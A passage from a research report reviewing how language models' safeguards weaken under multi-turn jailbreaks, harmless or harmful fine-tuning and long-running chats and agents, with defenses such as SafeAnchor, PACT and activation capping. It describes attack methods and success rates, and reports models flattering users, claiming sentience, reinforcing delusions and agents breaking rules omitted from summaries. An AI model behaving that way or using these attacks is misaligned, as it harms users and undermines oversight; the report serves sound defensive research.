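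- The theory does not treat the user's words differently from the model's own. A chat model could learn to expect bad text from users without becoming more likely to write it.
- The guarantee covers only the next sentence, and the experiments tested attitudes. Producing a long and accurate set of harmful instructions is a different task.

The theorem also fits many-shot jailbreaking better than Crescendo. Text drawn from the bad part of a model is bad behavior, much like the harmful answers in Anil and colleagues' invented dialogues. Crescendo's innocent question about the Winter War is about equally likely in good and bad conversations, so it should provide almost no evidence that a conversation is bad. One could redefine the two parts as history lessons and refusals, but nobody has measured β for those parts.

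Wolf and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much text an attacker needs, and the limit is higher for a conversation than for a single prompt. The model's early replies will probably be well behaved, and once they are in the context, the attacker has to supply more text to outweigh them. Because both figures are upper limits, this does not prove that conversations are harder to exploit, but the theory gives no reason to expect an advantage from dividing an attack into turns.

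### Too few long conversations in training

Developers have taught refusals mostly through single replies, often to short and explicit requests. A model could learn from this to refuse anything that looks like a blunt request, but learn much less about what to do 20 messages into a conversation. Refusals could then weaken in a long conversation because it is less like the examples the model learned from, even if nothing accumulates inside the model.

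This account predicts that training on long conversations will help, mainly at the lengths and in the styles it covers. Two attempts to train models against many-shot jailbreaking provide a rough test of this prediction.

Anil and colleagues trained models to respond harmlessly to attacks containing up to ten examples, then tested them with up to 30. The training made harmful answers less likely at the start but left the exponent *a* largely unchanged, so additional examples still weakened the protection at about the same rate. Reinforcement learning gave a similar result.

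In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) used much longer attacks. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 conversations, some harmless and some containing 8 to 65 bad examples followed by a proper reply. In tests with up to 48 examples, the curve became much flatter and on some datasets stopped falling. Two AI judges found almost no inappropriate replies at the maximum length, and the model also refused fewer harmless requests than before.

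The coverage account predicts this difference, because only Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks as long as those in their tests. The two teams also used different models, data and training settings, so length may not be the whole explanation. It is also unclear whether the second model learned a general rule. On one dataset the curve still sloped down, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start working again at about 256 examples, well beyond the model's context limit. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model on the same refusals, one copy in short conversations and the other in long ones, then test both at lengths neither had seen.

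The coverage and log-odds accounts are compatible. Training on short requests might lower the starting log-odds, while training on long conversations might reduce what each additional turn contributes. Wolf and colleagues found a hint that some training could instead increase that contribution. Their estimate of β was about five times larger for the chat version of Llama 2 than for the version without safety training. They conjecture that training made bad behavior rarer but also more distinct, so that each bad sentence had a larger effect.

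### The foot-in-the-door effect

In 1966, the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published *Compliance Without Pressure*, a study of how small favors lead to larger ones. In one experiment, they phoned women in California and asked a few questions about household products. A few days later, they asked the women to let a team of men spend two hours going through their cupboards and listing the contents. About 53% of those who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of women who received only the large request.

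Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect. A common explanation is that people who agree to a small request begin to see themselves as helpful and want to keep acting that way. The effect is less dependable than the original experiment suggests. Later meta-analyses found a small average effect across studies, and many individual studies found none.

Several attacks on language models take their name or design from this research. *D-Judge* (2026), for example, links gradual escalation to small commitments that reduce resistance to later requests. But an attack that copies the form of the human technique can succeed for other reasons. A model's earlier replies stay in its context and might lead it to continue in the same role, but any other text showing an assistant that complies might have the same effect.

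It is also unclear whether the early replies in these attacks amount to a commitment. Kumarappan and Mujoo wrote conversations about illegal activity that begin with questions about what a crime is, how courts punish it, and past cases. Answering these questions doesn't involve agreeing to anything objectionable. The replies do establish a topic and a respectable setting, which could affect the final answer even without any pressure to be consistent.

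Some attacks also succeed too quickly for commitment to build up. *PsychJail* (2026) describes an attack that learns to use persuasion over up to five turns. Against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it succeeded on 67% of requests with the first message and 80% within three turns. The researchers trained the attack to favor early success, so this is not evidence about gradual attacks in general. But it does show that a multi-turn persuasive attack can get most of its successes from the first message.

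In *D-Judge*, rewriting only the model's first reply substantially reduced the success of a multi-turn attack. The rewriting was designed to mislead the attacker's own judge, which then rated a harmless reply as harmful progress and steered the attack badly. The result shows that the attacker depends on accurate feedback, but it reveals little about commitment, or whether the model feels bound by what it said earlier.

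### Order, refusals and authorship

The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict about changes to the conversation history.

| Account | Order of earlier messages | An inserted refusal | Who wrote the earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step limit | Matters if the limit applies to the jump between messages | No effect | No effect |
| Simple addition of evidence | No effect | Subtracts the same amount in any position | No effect if the words are the same |
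| Missing training coverage | Matters if some orders look more like the training examples | Helps if training showed refusals continuing | Matters if the speaker labels are unfamiliar |
| Commitment | Small requests must come before large ones | Helps by committing the model to refusing | The model's own replies should matter most |

Simple addition can't explain why order sometimes matters, because a sum is the same in any order. Shuffling the history reduced compliance with STAR and cut the success of graded questions on both Vicuna models by about three-quarters. Order made little difference on Mistral and Qwen2, so addition may be a fair approximation for some models. The Bayesian account can still hold if the evidence from each turn depends on the turns before it. For example, a question about how to make something means more after the conversation has established what the thing is.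 That version is more realistic, but it can't predict the effect of shuffling until someone measures how the turns interact.

Inserted refusals reduced compliance in the STAR experiments, so a simple step limit cannot be the complete explanation. The effect also depended on where the refusals were placed, which simple addition would not predict. Refusals helped much less against many-shot jailbreaking, where placing examples of refusals before an attack with 205 harmful examples lowered its success only from 61% to 54%. If evidence accumulates, a few refusals should have little effect against so many harmful examples. Early refusals may also count for less than late ones. Written warnings before and after the same attack reduced its success to 2%, so more matters than the number of examples on each side.

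Whether the model wrote the earlier replies itself seems to matter less than a strong version of the commitment account predicts. In many-shot jailbreaking, the model complies after reading harmful replies it never wrote. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that their harm readings barely changed when they presented a whole Crescendo exchange as the user's text. Hiding the model's earlier replies had more effect in some conversations, but that removed the replies' content as well as any commitment.

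The labels that mark each speaker may still matter, but two experiments conflict on how. When Anil and colleagues swapped, translated or replaced the labels in their invented dialogues, the attack on Claude 2.0 seemed to become slightly more effective. They suggest this was because the new format was less familiar from safety training. When Ackerman and Panickssery replaced Llama-3.1-8B's standard labels with invented ones, the attack weakened, and on three of four datasets the inappropriate replies stopped even without further training. Llama may give more weight to text marked as its own, whoever wrote it.

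## Does fine-tuning remove safeguards gradually or all at once?

Fine-tuning can remove a model's safety behavior abruptly. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, and it stopped refusing altogether, according to *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025). Qi's team also found that fine-tuning on a few thousand harmless examples could reduce the accuracy of the model's refusals by up to 30%.

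A newer experiment shows how quickly harmful examples take effect. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, to sort news articles by topic. They replaced some of the 5,000 training examples with harmful ones, then tested the model on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Harmful examples among the 5,000 | Attack success rate |
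|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 7.0% |
| None | 8.0% |
| 250 | 93.0% |
| 500 | 95.0% |

This model did not withstand a sudden attack in training, although chat models often withstand one in conversation. Gradual or harmless-looking training may therefore matter mainly because it gets past the people and programs that screen training data. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that harmless examples can weaken safety behavior and still pass filters for toxic content. A company that only wants to adapt a model to its own work can unintentionally weaken the model's safety behavior in the same way.

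Fine-tuning on harmless data does not always weaken safeguards. Training Qwen to sort news articles barely changed its refusals, whereas *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded more often on two older models after fine-tuning on math problems, movie reviews or code. The content of the training data seems to matter more than changing the weights. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a model trained on its own answers to a harmless dataset's questions became only slightly less safe, while training on the dataset's original answers reduced safety much more.

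### Why safety behavior may be easy to train away

One explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, as Qi and colleagues argued in later work summarized in *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026). A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so a reply that opens with "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal and one that opens with "Sure" usually continues as an answer. If this is right, fine-tuning would only have to change how replies begin to remove the safeguards.

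For a single request, this change could be abrupt. If "I" is slightly more likely than "Sure" as the first word of the reply, a small shift in the weights can make "Sure" more likely and turn a refusal into an answer. Across hundreds of requests, these changes would happen at different times, so the refusal rate would fall more smoothly.

Wang, Shi and colleagues compared a safety-trained model with its untrained counterpart and picked the 50 tokens that safety training had made most likely in replies to harmful requests, including "I", "cannot" and "but". Making these tokens more likely in Qwen2.5-7B cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same to random tokens had almost no effect. Blocking the 50 tokens instead raised the rate only to 41.5%. The tokens are enough to produce refusals, but the model can often avoid a harmful answer without them.

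A second explanation treats all the weights of a model as one point in a space with billions of dimensions. In 2024, ShengYun Peng and colleagues moved models away from their safety-trained weights θ in a random direction *d* and measured the attack success rate *S* at each distance α:

f(α) = S(θ + αd)

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reported in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that small movements of a model's weights made little difference, but beyond a certain distance safety behavior collapsed almost at once, while general abilities declined gradually. Peng and colleagues called the region where safety behavior holds the "safety basin". Many harmless-looking updates could end in a sudden failure because small steps in a consistent direction eventually reach the basin's edge. Random movements may overstate the basin's size, though, because training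 pushes the weights in particular directions, where the edge could be much closer.

The third idea is elasticity, a tendency to return to the behavior learned in pretraining, the model's first training on large amounts of text. Jiaming Ji and colleagues described it in 2024 as a pull from each dataset *D* that the model has learned from:

pull of D ∝ |D| × ΔKL(model ‖ D)

Here |*D*| is the size of the dataset, and the KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities differ from those in the data. Pretraining data is vastly larger than safety data, so it has a stronger influence on how the model changes under further training. Bach and colleagues report that Ji's team found that models with more safety training reverted faster, and that larger models declined quickly at first and more slowly afterwards.

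### A law for damage that starts slowly

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that harmless fine-tuning damages safety behavior because training may start out perpendicular to the directions in weight space that the behavior depends on, but then curve towards them. If there are only a few such directions, training on an unrelated task should hardly affect safety without this curving, because in so many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any small set of others.

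They measure damage as the fall in the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal replies, and they assume that the original model's replies are already ideal. For a small change in the weights, Δθ, the damage is then approximately

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where *F*, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the model's output probabilities react to movement in each direction. The argument needs three conditions:

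- A few directions account for nearly all of the sensitivity in *F*, and each has a sensitivity of at least λ.
- The first fine-tuning update is nearly perpendicular to those directions, with a component along them of at most ε.
- The fine-tuning path bends towards them with a strength of at least γ, because the slope of the training loss changes as the weights move.

After training for a short time *t*, movement along the sensitive directions, weighted by *F*, is at least

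(γ/2)t² − εt − O(t³)

where O(t³) is an error no larger than some multiple of *t*³. Damage grows with the square of this movement, so Springer and colleagues conclude that early in training it is

Ω(λγ²t⁴)

which means at least some constant times λγ²*t*⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply this minimum by 16. If damage followed the formula exactly, only a ten-thousandth of it would occur in the first tenth of the period. The curve is smooth, but someone who tested the model only occasionally could easily mistake it for a sudden break.

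The law applies only to a short initial period, and only if ε is negligible. Otherwise, the εt term is larger than the *t*² term at the very start. The estimate of damage also has an error that can grow with the cube of the distance the weights have moved. Over a short enough time, a cube is larger than a fourth power, so this error must also stay small for the law to hold.

The main experiments do not test the fourth power, because they measure harmfulness after training, not during it. They do show that a few directions dominate *F*. When Springer and colleagues trained all the weights, most of the datasets that did the most damage also moved the weights further along the sensitive directions. This relationship did not hold with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the originals unchanged. Two harmless datasets did no measurable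 damage to Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA. On a scale from 1 to 5, its harmfulness score was 1.11 before training and 1.10 after.

A slow start does not require curvature. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula in which a small training update changes the probability *p* of a safe reply by an amount proportional to

p(1 − p) × (push from training)

If fine-tuning pushed equally hard at every update, the log-odds of a safe reply would fall by the same amount each time. As in a conversation where every turn adds the same evidence, equal steps in log-odds barely change a probability near 0% or 100% but change it quickly in between, so steady training could produce a late and rapid loss of refusals. In practice the push varies, partly because of a rebound that, according to the theory, helps reverse earlier training.

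The explanations differ in the course of decline they predict:

| Explanation | Expected decline during training |
|---|---|
| First tokens | Sudden for one request, smoother across many |
| Safety basin | Almost none, then a sudden break |
| Elasticity | Fast at first, then slower |
| Curvature | Slow at first, then faster |
| Constant push on log-odds | Slow, then fast, then slow |

### Steady drift in the weights, late collapse in behavior

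Wang, Zhang and colleagues tracked models during fine-tuning to see whether they lost their safeguards gradually or all at once. They trained a copy of each model on harmful examples and used the resulting change in its weights as a "danger direction". They then fine-tuned the original on harmless instructions and measured how far its weights drifted in that direction.

During fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from the Dolly dataset, the drift rose quickly from 0 to about 6, while a safety score assigned by another model fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.0. Five of the six combinations of model and dataset showed this two-phase pattern. In the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B on the Alpaca dataset, safety declined more evenly.

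This result fits the safety basin and the log-odds account better than elasticity, which predicts the fastest loss at the start. It only partly supports the curvature argument, because damage began slowly but the weights moved in the danger direction from the beginning instead of curving towards it. This doesn't refute the argument, since the danger direction may not be one of the sensitive directions that Springer and colleagues describe. The safety score also isn't a refusal rate, and its scale could make the late drop look steeper or shallower than the change in refusals.

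The researchers gave the model extra safety training to find a "safety direction" in its weights. Harmless fine-tuning barely moved the weights along this direction, so it did not simply reverse the extra training. This also counts against a literal version of elasticity, although the extra training may have changed different weights from the original safety training.

Other studies also report abrupt changes. Springer and colleagues cite work in which refusals fell sharply within five updates on harmless data. They also cite research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as poor medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. In some of those experiments, the model seemed stable for several updates and then changed rapidly.

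A model's behavior can change suddenly even when its weights change gradually. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the general point that internal and behavioral changes may happen at different times during training, and that one may be more abrupt than the other. A developer who tests only whether the model refuses harmful requests might therefore see little wrong for much of a fine-tuning run, even once the weights have moved most of the way to the point where the safeguards fail.

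### Erosion over several rounds of training

Companies often fine-tune a model more than once as their needs change. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects, one after another, using 5,000 examples for each. They measured safety with a score out of 100 that averages refusal rate, truthfulness and freedom from bias. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with SafeAnchor, the protective method they propose.

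| After training on | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 81.6 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the model's safety score fell by 8 to 18 points in each round. Guo and colleagues describe the first three losses as accelerating, but the second and third (16.8 and 17.9 points) differ by less than the usual variation between repeated runs. There is no sign of a threshold beyond which safety collapses. The study could easily have missed one, though, because it measured safety only between rounds and combined refusals with two other qualities that may decline differently.

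If each subject removed a fixed amount of safety, the order of training would not matter. It hardly did in this study, where ordinary models scored between 40.5 and 44.9 across all six orders of medicine, law and code. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions in all six orders. Attacks always succeeded more often at the end than on the original model, but the size of the increase did depend on the order, and much of the variation came after the last task.

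Bach and colleagues also found that the order of training mattered in a sequence of four tasks. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on randomly selected examples, the attack success rate was 7.8% in one order and 15.5% in another. How much safety a model loses in one round can evidently depend on what it learned earlier, so a developer can't estimate the total loss by testing each dataset separately on the original model.

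### Limiting the damage

Before each round of training, SafeAnchor identifies the directions in weight space that most affect the model's responses to 500 safety examples. During training, it removes most of the movement along these directions. After each round, it compares the model's refusal rate with the original model's, and if the rate has fallen by more than 5%, it briefly retrains the model on safety examples.

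Most of the benefit came from restricting movement, which alone raised the safety score after three subjects from 43.6 to 82.4. The remaining parts raised it to 85.2. The check after each round led to retraining only three times in 15 rounds. A short retraining session may be enough, because Huang, Chen and Dong found that models relearn lost safety behavior faster than they first learned it.

These results are also relevant to the curvature argument. Springer and colleagues warn that blocking a fixed set of directions protects a model only temporarily, because the sensitive directions shift as the weights change. Guo and colleagues recalculated the directions after each round, which raised the score after three subjects from 80.1 to 85.2. But even the original directions preserved most of the model's safety over three rounds.

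Another approach is to leave out the examples that do the most damage. A developer can calculate the gradient for each training example, which is the change in the weights that would most reduce the model's error on that example. Bach and colleagues kept only the examples whose gradients were close to the median size. The table shows the average attack success rate over four rounds of training.

| Model | All examples | Random selection | Medium gradients only |
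|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

Training on fewer examples helped a little, but choosing the right ones helped much more. The examples with the largest gradients mostly had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, where the safety-trained model would have written at length. This fits the first-token explanation, since such examples teach a model to open its replies differently. There is also some support for elasticity, since training on large-gradient examples left both models tested slightly closer to their pretrained versions than training on medium-gradient ones did.

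Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead score examples by the direction in which training on them would move the model's weights. Examples count as risky if they would move the weights towards a harmful copy of the model and away from a safer one. To test the score, they fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen3-8B on 1,000 Dolly examples from each of five risk levels. From the highest level to the lowest, the attack success rates were 71.27%, 29.45%, 10.18%, 7.27% and 2.55%. With the number of examples fixed, the damage depended heavily on their content. A score like this could help developers catch risky data that toxicity filters miss.

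PACT, a method from Wang, Shi and colleagues, constrains what the model learns without changing the training data. It keeps the probabilities of the 50 safety tokens close to their values in the original model. In the news experiment with 500 harmful examples, PACT reduced the attack success rate from 95.0% to 13.5%. With math problems instead of news, the rate fell from 94.5% to 29.5%, and math accuracy barely changed. These were single runs containing openly harmful data, so they do not show how well PACT would work over many rounds.

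PACT's success is weaker evidence for the first-token explanation than it might seem. Constraining only the 50 tokens, instead of the whole vocabulary, lowered the attack success rate only from 73.0% to 69.0%. Giving more weight to the most important tokens lowered it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from changing how PACT uses the original model as a reference. Even the original model becomes less likely to refuse when its input contains a harmful request followed by the start of a compliant answer, so PACT also uses the probabilities the model produces when the request is left out.

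Protecting safeguards during fine-tuning can also make a model refuse too much. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 safety examples into each round of training. On Mistral-7B, this brought the attack success rate an average of 51.1 percentage points below the original model's, but refusals of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous rose by 53.4 points. Training the model to match the original's output probabilities on the same examples had much smaller effects, lowering attack success by 5.4 points and raising mistaken refusals by 5.1. None of the eight benchmarks in *SafeAnchor* tests for mistaken refusals, so a similar increase may have gone unmeasured there.

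### One long run or several short ones

No study found for this report was designed to compare two copies of a model trained on the same examples for the same total time, one in a single run and the other in several. In *SafeAnchor*, for example, each new subject added 5,000 examples, so the amount of training grew with the number of rounds.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado came closest to running the missing test. Two of their sequences begin with a single run on 5,000 code examples, and another splits 5,000 code examples across three runs. Comparing the refusal rate after the single run with the rate after the last of the three shorter runs would provide much of that test.

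A little evidence suggests that making individual updates smaller offers little protection if they lead in the same direction. When Bach and colleagues limited gradient size during training, the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 36.7% to 31.2%, and a stricter limit did no better. The test is imperfect, however, because they trained with AdamW, which rescales each update according to the size of recent gradients and so partly cancels the limit.

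If the effects of training simply add up, one run and several should do about the same damage. Several runs could do more for incidental reasons, since each one usually restarts with large updates and, with LoRA, adds a new set of weights. Training on one subject at a time could also have a different effect from mixing subjects. A good experiment would therefore include a third copy of the model, trained on the examples in the same order as the divided version but without restarts.

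Dividing the training into rounds can also make the loss harder for a developer to notice. With SafeAnchor's protection, the model never lost more than 2.7 points in a round. A developer who compared each version only with the previous one and accepted losses of up to 3 points would have approved all five rounds, even though the model lost 9.8 points in total.

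## Do long chats and agents drift when nobody is attacking them?

Long chats and long-running agents can become less safe without an attacker. In the best-supported cases, which come from controlled experiments, agents broke a rule because a summary had left it out or because they saw that another agent had broken it and got away with it. Both failures can happen in a single step rather than gradually. The evidence that safeguards wear down in ordinary chats is weaker, and much of it comes from OpenAI's account of its own product and from conversations with simulated users.

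Observations of real use show that a failure happened to someone, but long conversations tend to differ from short ones in subject and mood, so length may not be the cause. A controlled experiment can identify a cause, though usually in an artificial setting. A simulation built on assumptions about how agents behave shows only what follows from those assumptions.

Models generally get worse as their context grows, so a model that breaks a safety rule late in a conversation may have become worse at following instructions of any kind. Distinguishing this general decline from a specific weakening of safety behavior requires a comparison, such as an equally long conversation about something harmless, or the same amount of text with the rule still visible.

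### What OpenAI has reported about long chats

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

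The statement is credible because OpenAI can see how people use ChatGPT and was admitting a fault in its own product. But OpenAI didn't give a failure rate, say how long a chat runs before the problem begins, or compare the loss of safety with any decline in the model's other abilities.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* covered the admission alongside a lawsuit by Maria and Matt Raine, who allege that ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son. No court had ruled on these allegations, and even if one upheld them, a single case could not show whether the length of the conversations, their subject or something else caused the model's replies.

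Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations. OpenAI based these conversations on real situations and chose them because the models were likely to fail, so everyday reliability is probably higher. But OpenAI does not say how long the conversations were, or whether the 95% refers to replies or whole conversations. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of failing, 92% of 50-reply conversations would contain at least one failure.

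In a separate test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new model scored 91%. The two figures come from different sets of conversations, so they don't mean that the model was safer in long ones.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that updates to ChatGPT improved its rate of safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

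These tests also measure whether the model notices that an earlier message changes the meaning of a later request, which is different from erosion. A model could fail them by judging the latest message in isolation, even if its tendency to refuse openly harmful requests never weakened. The same updates introduced safety summaries, short notes about serious warning signs that ChatGPT can consult in a later conversation.

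### Real conversations that go wrong after the first reply

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, to study behavior that might encourage an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, such as flattering users or failing to tell them that they are talking to an AI. It did not measure refusals of harmful requests.

For the multi-turn test, the researchers selected 229 conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable but a later one was not. They gave 16 other models the real conversation up to each user message and judged the replies. Fifteen of these models had also taken the single-message test, and all 15 broke at least one rule in a larger share of conversations than of single messages. Grok-4.7, the best performer, did so in 39% of conversations and 32% of single messages.

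This increase does not show that the models got worse as the conversations went on. The researchers counted a rule as broken if any reply broke it, so longer conversations gave the models more chances to fail. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the increase, and it could explain all of it for some models. Grok-4.7 failed 13.8% of the checks on opening messages and 20.1% in the longer conversations. If its failure rate stayed at 13.8% and its replies were independent, it would fail 25.7% of checks over two replies, which is more than it actually did.

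The selection also makes late failures look more common than they are in ordinary use, because the set includes only conversations where ChatGPT failed late. The study has no comparison group of equally long conversations that went well.

The change in the models' ranking is more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked sixth on opening messages but 14th in the conversations, where it dropped mainly because it flattered users and imitated casual human speech far more often. Single-message tests can therefore be misleading even about short, ordinary conversations.

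Huang and colleagues also cite a study by Jared Moore and others of chat logs from users who reported psychological harm. Chatbots claimed to be sentient much more often in the longer conversations. These were real conversations, but longer chats may lead to such claims, or people may keep talking to a chatbot because it makes them.

Most experiments use the developer API rather than the public chat product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots reinforce delusional beliefs, found large differences between the two. It also found that conversations with nearly the same overall amount of a behavior could develop very differently from turn to turn, so an average over the whole conversation can't show whether a model drifted.

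### How conversations move a model away from its default persona

Training gives a chat model a default persona, the helpful assistant that users normally meet. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that tracks how closely the model keeps to this persona. They studied Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters.

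They had each model play 275 roles, ranging from consultant to ghost. For each role, they combined five different instructions with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies. They collected the same number of replies from the model in its default persona. After discarding replies in which the model hadn't taken on the role, they averaged the activations over the remaining replies and subtracted:

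Assistant Axis = (average for the default persona) − (average for the fully played roles)

Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction with a similar subtraction. Lu and colleagues also calculated the main direction along which the roles differed, without using the default persona. At each model's middle layer, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis. Resemblance to the assistant therefore seems to be a major difference between personas, not just a product of the subtraction.

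When the researchers pushed activations away from the assistant end of the axis, models more often claimed to be a person or some other being. Pushing activations towards that end made models less likely to give harmful answers while playing a harmful character.

To study ordinary conversations, Lu and colleagues had three other AI models play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their default persona when discussing code or helping with writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user.

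The coding conversations could run for just as many turns without much drift, so the number of turns alone can't explain the drift in other conversations. This comparison only partly controls for length, because the amount of text may have differed between topics.

The meaning of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This is what one would expect if each message sets the model's position regardless of where it was before, because the size of the move would then also depend on the previous message.

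So the model's behavior seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on how long the conversation has gone on. The two effects are hard to separate completely, because the latest message also depends on what came before. If a user grows more distressed at every turn, even a model that responds only to the latest message could decline steadily.

In one example, Qwen agreed to play a dealer in inside information and gave unethical advice. The user then asked several practical questions, and Qwen's activations returned to the assistant's normal range. Qwen had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one in half of the repeated runs. This kind of drift can evidently reverse within the same conversation.

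Moving away from the default persona does not always make a model harmful. In another test, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. Qwen's distance from the assistant end correlated moderately with its rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). Playing an angel moved it about as far as playing a demon, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon.

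That test moved the model by explicitly assigning it a role. The evidence that drift in ordinary conversation leads to harm comes from a few case studies. In these, the tested model moved away from its default persona while talking to a simulated user who was distressed or increasingly delusional, and it began to support the user's delusions or isolation. These cases show that this can happen, but not how often.

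### What activation capping does

Lu and colleagues also tested a way to limit this movement, which they call activation capping. At each token, it changes the activations *h* as follows:

new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest position allowed along it. If *h* is below τ along the axis, the formula moves it up to τ and leaves everything perpendicular to the axis unchanged. Otherwise, *h* stays as it is. Because τ is fixed, a long series of small movements cannot add up to a position below it.

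The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their role-playing data, which was close to the average for the default persona. They applied the cap to eight adjacent layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama. The cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that assigned the model a harmful persona. It did not lower performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved it.

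Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and limits and used these same tests to choose the best one, so the cap might do somewhat worse on new tests. The prompts were also sudden attacks that presented the persona and the harmful question together, so we can infer little about gradual drift from the 60% figure.

To test the cap against drift, they replayed the case studies with the cap in place and the same user messages. The models no longer encouraged delusions or isolation, and they suggested that the user also talk to other people. A real user would have reacted to the new replies, so a replay cannot show where the conversation would have gone.

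### Simulated evidence about long-running agents

Agents can run for far longer than most chats, but one widely cited paper on agent drift relies on a simulation and did not observe any running agents. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) models 847 workflows using assumed characteristics of GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models. It projects that drift reduces the share of tasks a group of agents completes from 87.3% to 50.6%, and that it becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions.

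These numbers cannot show that real agents drift, or how quickly. Part of the comparison is also circular. Rath classifies a system as drifting if it scores low on a stability index, which partly depends on how often people have to step in. The paper then reports that people step in about three times as often in drifting systems.

Tests on real agents rarely cover long periods. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers from 2021 to April 2026 and found no benchmark for threats that build up over several sessions. The review mostly left out industry reports, where companies might describe such failures. The experiments below used real models, but none ran an agent for days.

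### Rules that disappear from an agent's summary

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents still follow a rule given at the start of a session after a summary replaces the older part of their context. One rule forbade sending email outside the company. After some routine work, the user asked for something that would break the rule, and a program checked what the agent tried to do. Chen ran nine such tasks three times on each of seven models.

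| What the agent could read | Attempts to break the rule |
|---|---|
| History with no rule | 47% |
| Full history, including the rule | 0% |
| Summary of the history | 30% |

The agents broke rules because the summaries omitted those rules. Chen had three AI models judge whether each of 81 summaries still included the rule. Agents broke the rule 40% of the time when it was missing and never when it was still there.

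Chen also ran a control for general decline in long contexts, using GLM-5.1. With the full history of 5,900 tokens, GLM-5.1 never broke the rule. With a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time, and adding the rule back to the same summary reduced this to zero. This is strong evidence that the missing rule caused the failures. But the control covers only one model, and 5,900 tokens is short for models that can read hundreds of thousands.

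Rules may also lose influence while still in the context. Chen cites a 2026 study by Gamage in which instructions not to do something weakened as conversations got longer. Gamage attributes this to the model spreading its attention over more text.

The model that writes the summary can be different from the one that acts on it, so Chen tested several combinations. The table shows how often agents broke rules in 15 runs of each.

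| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

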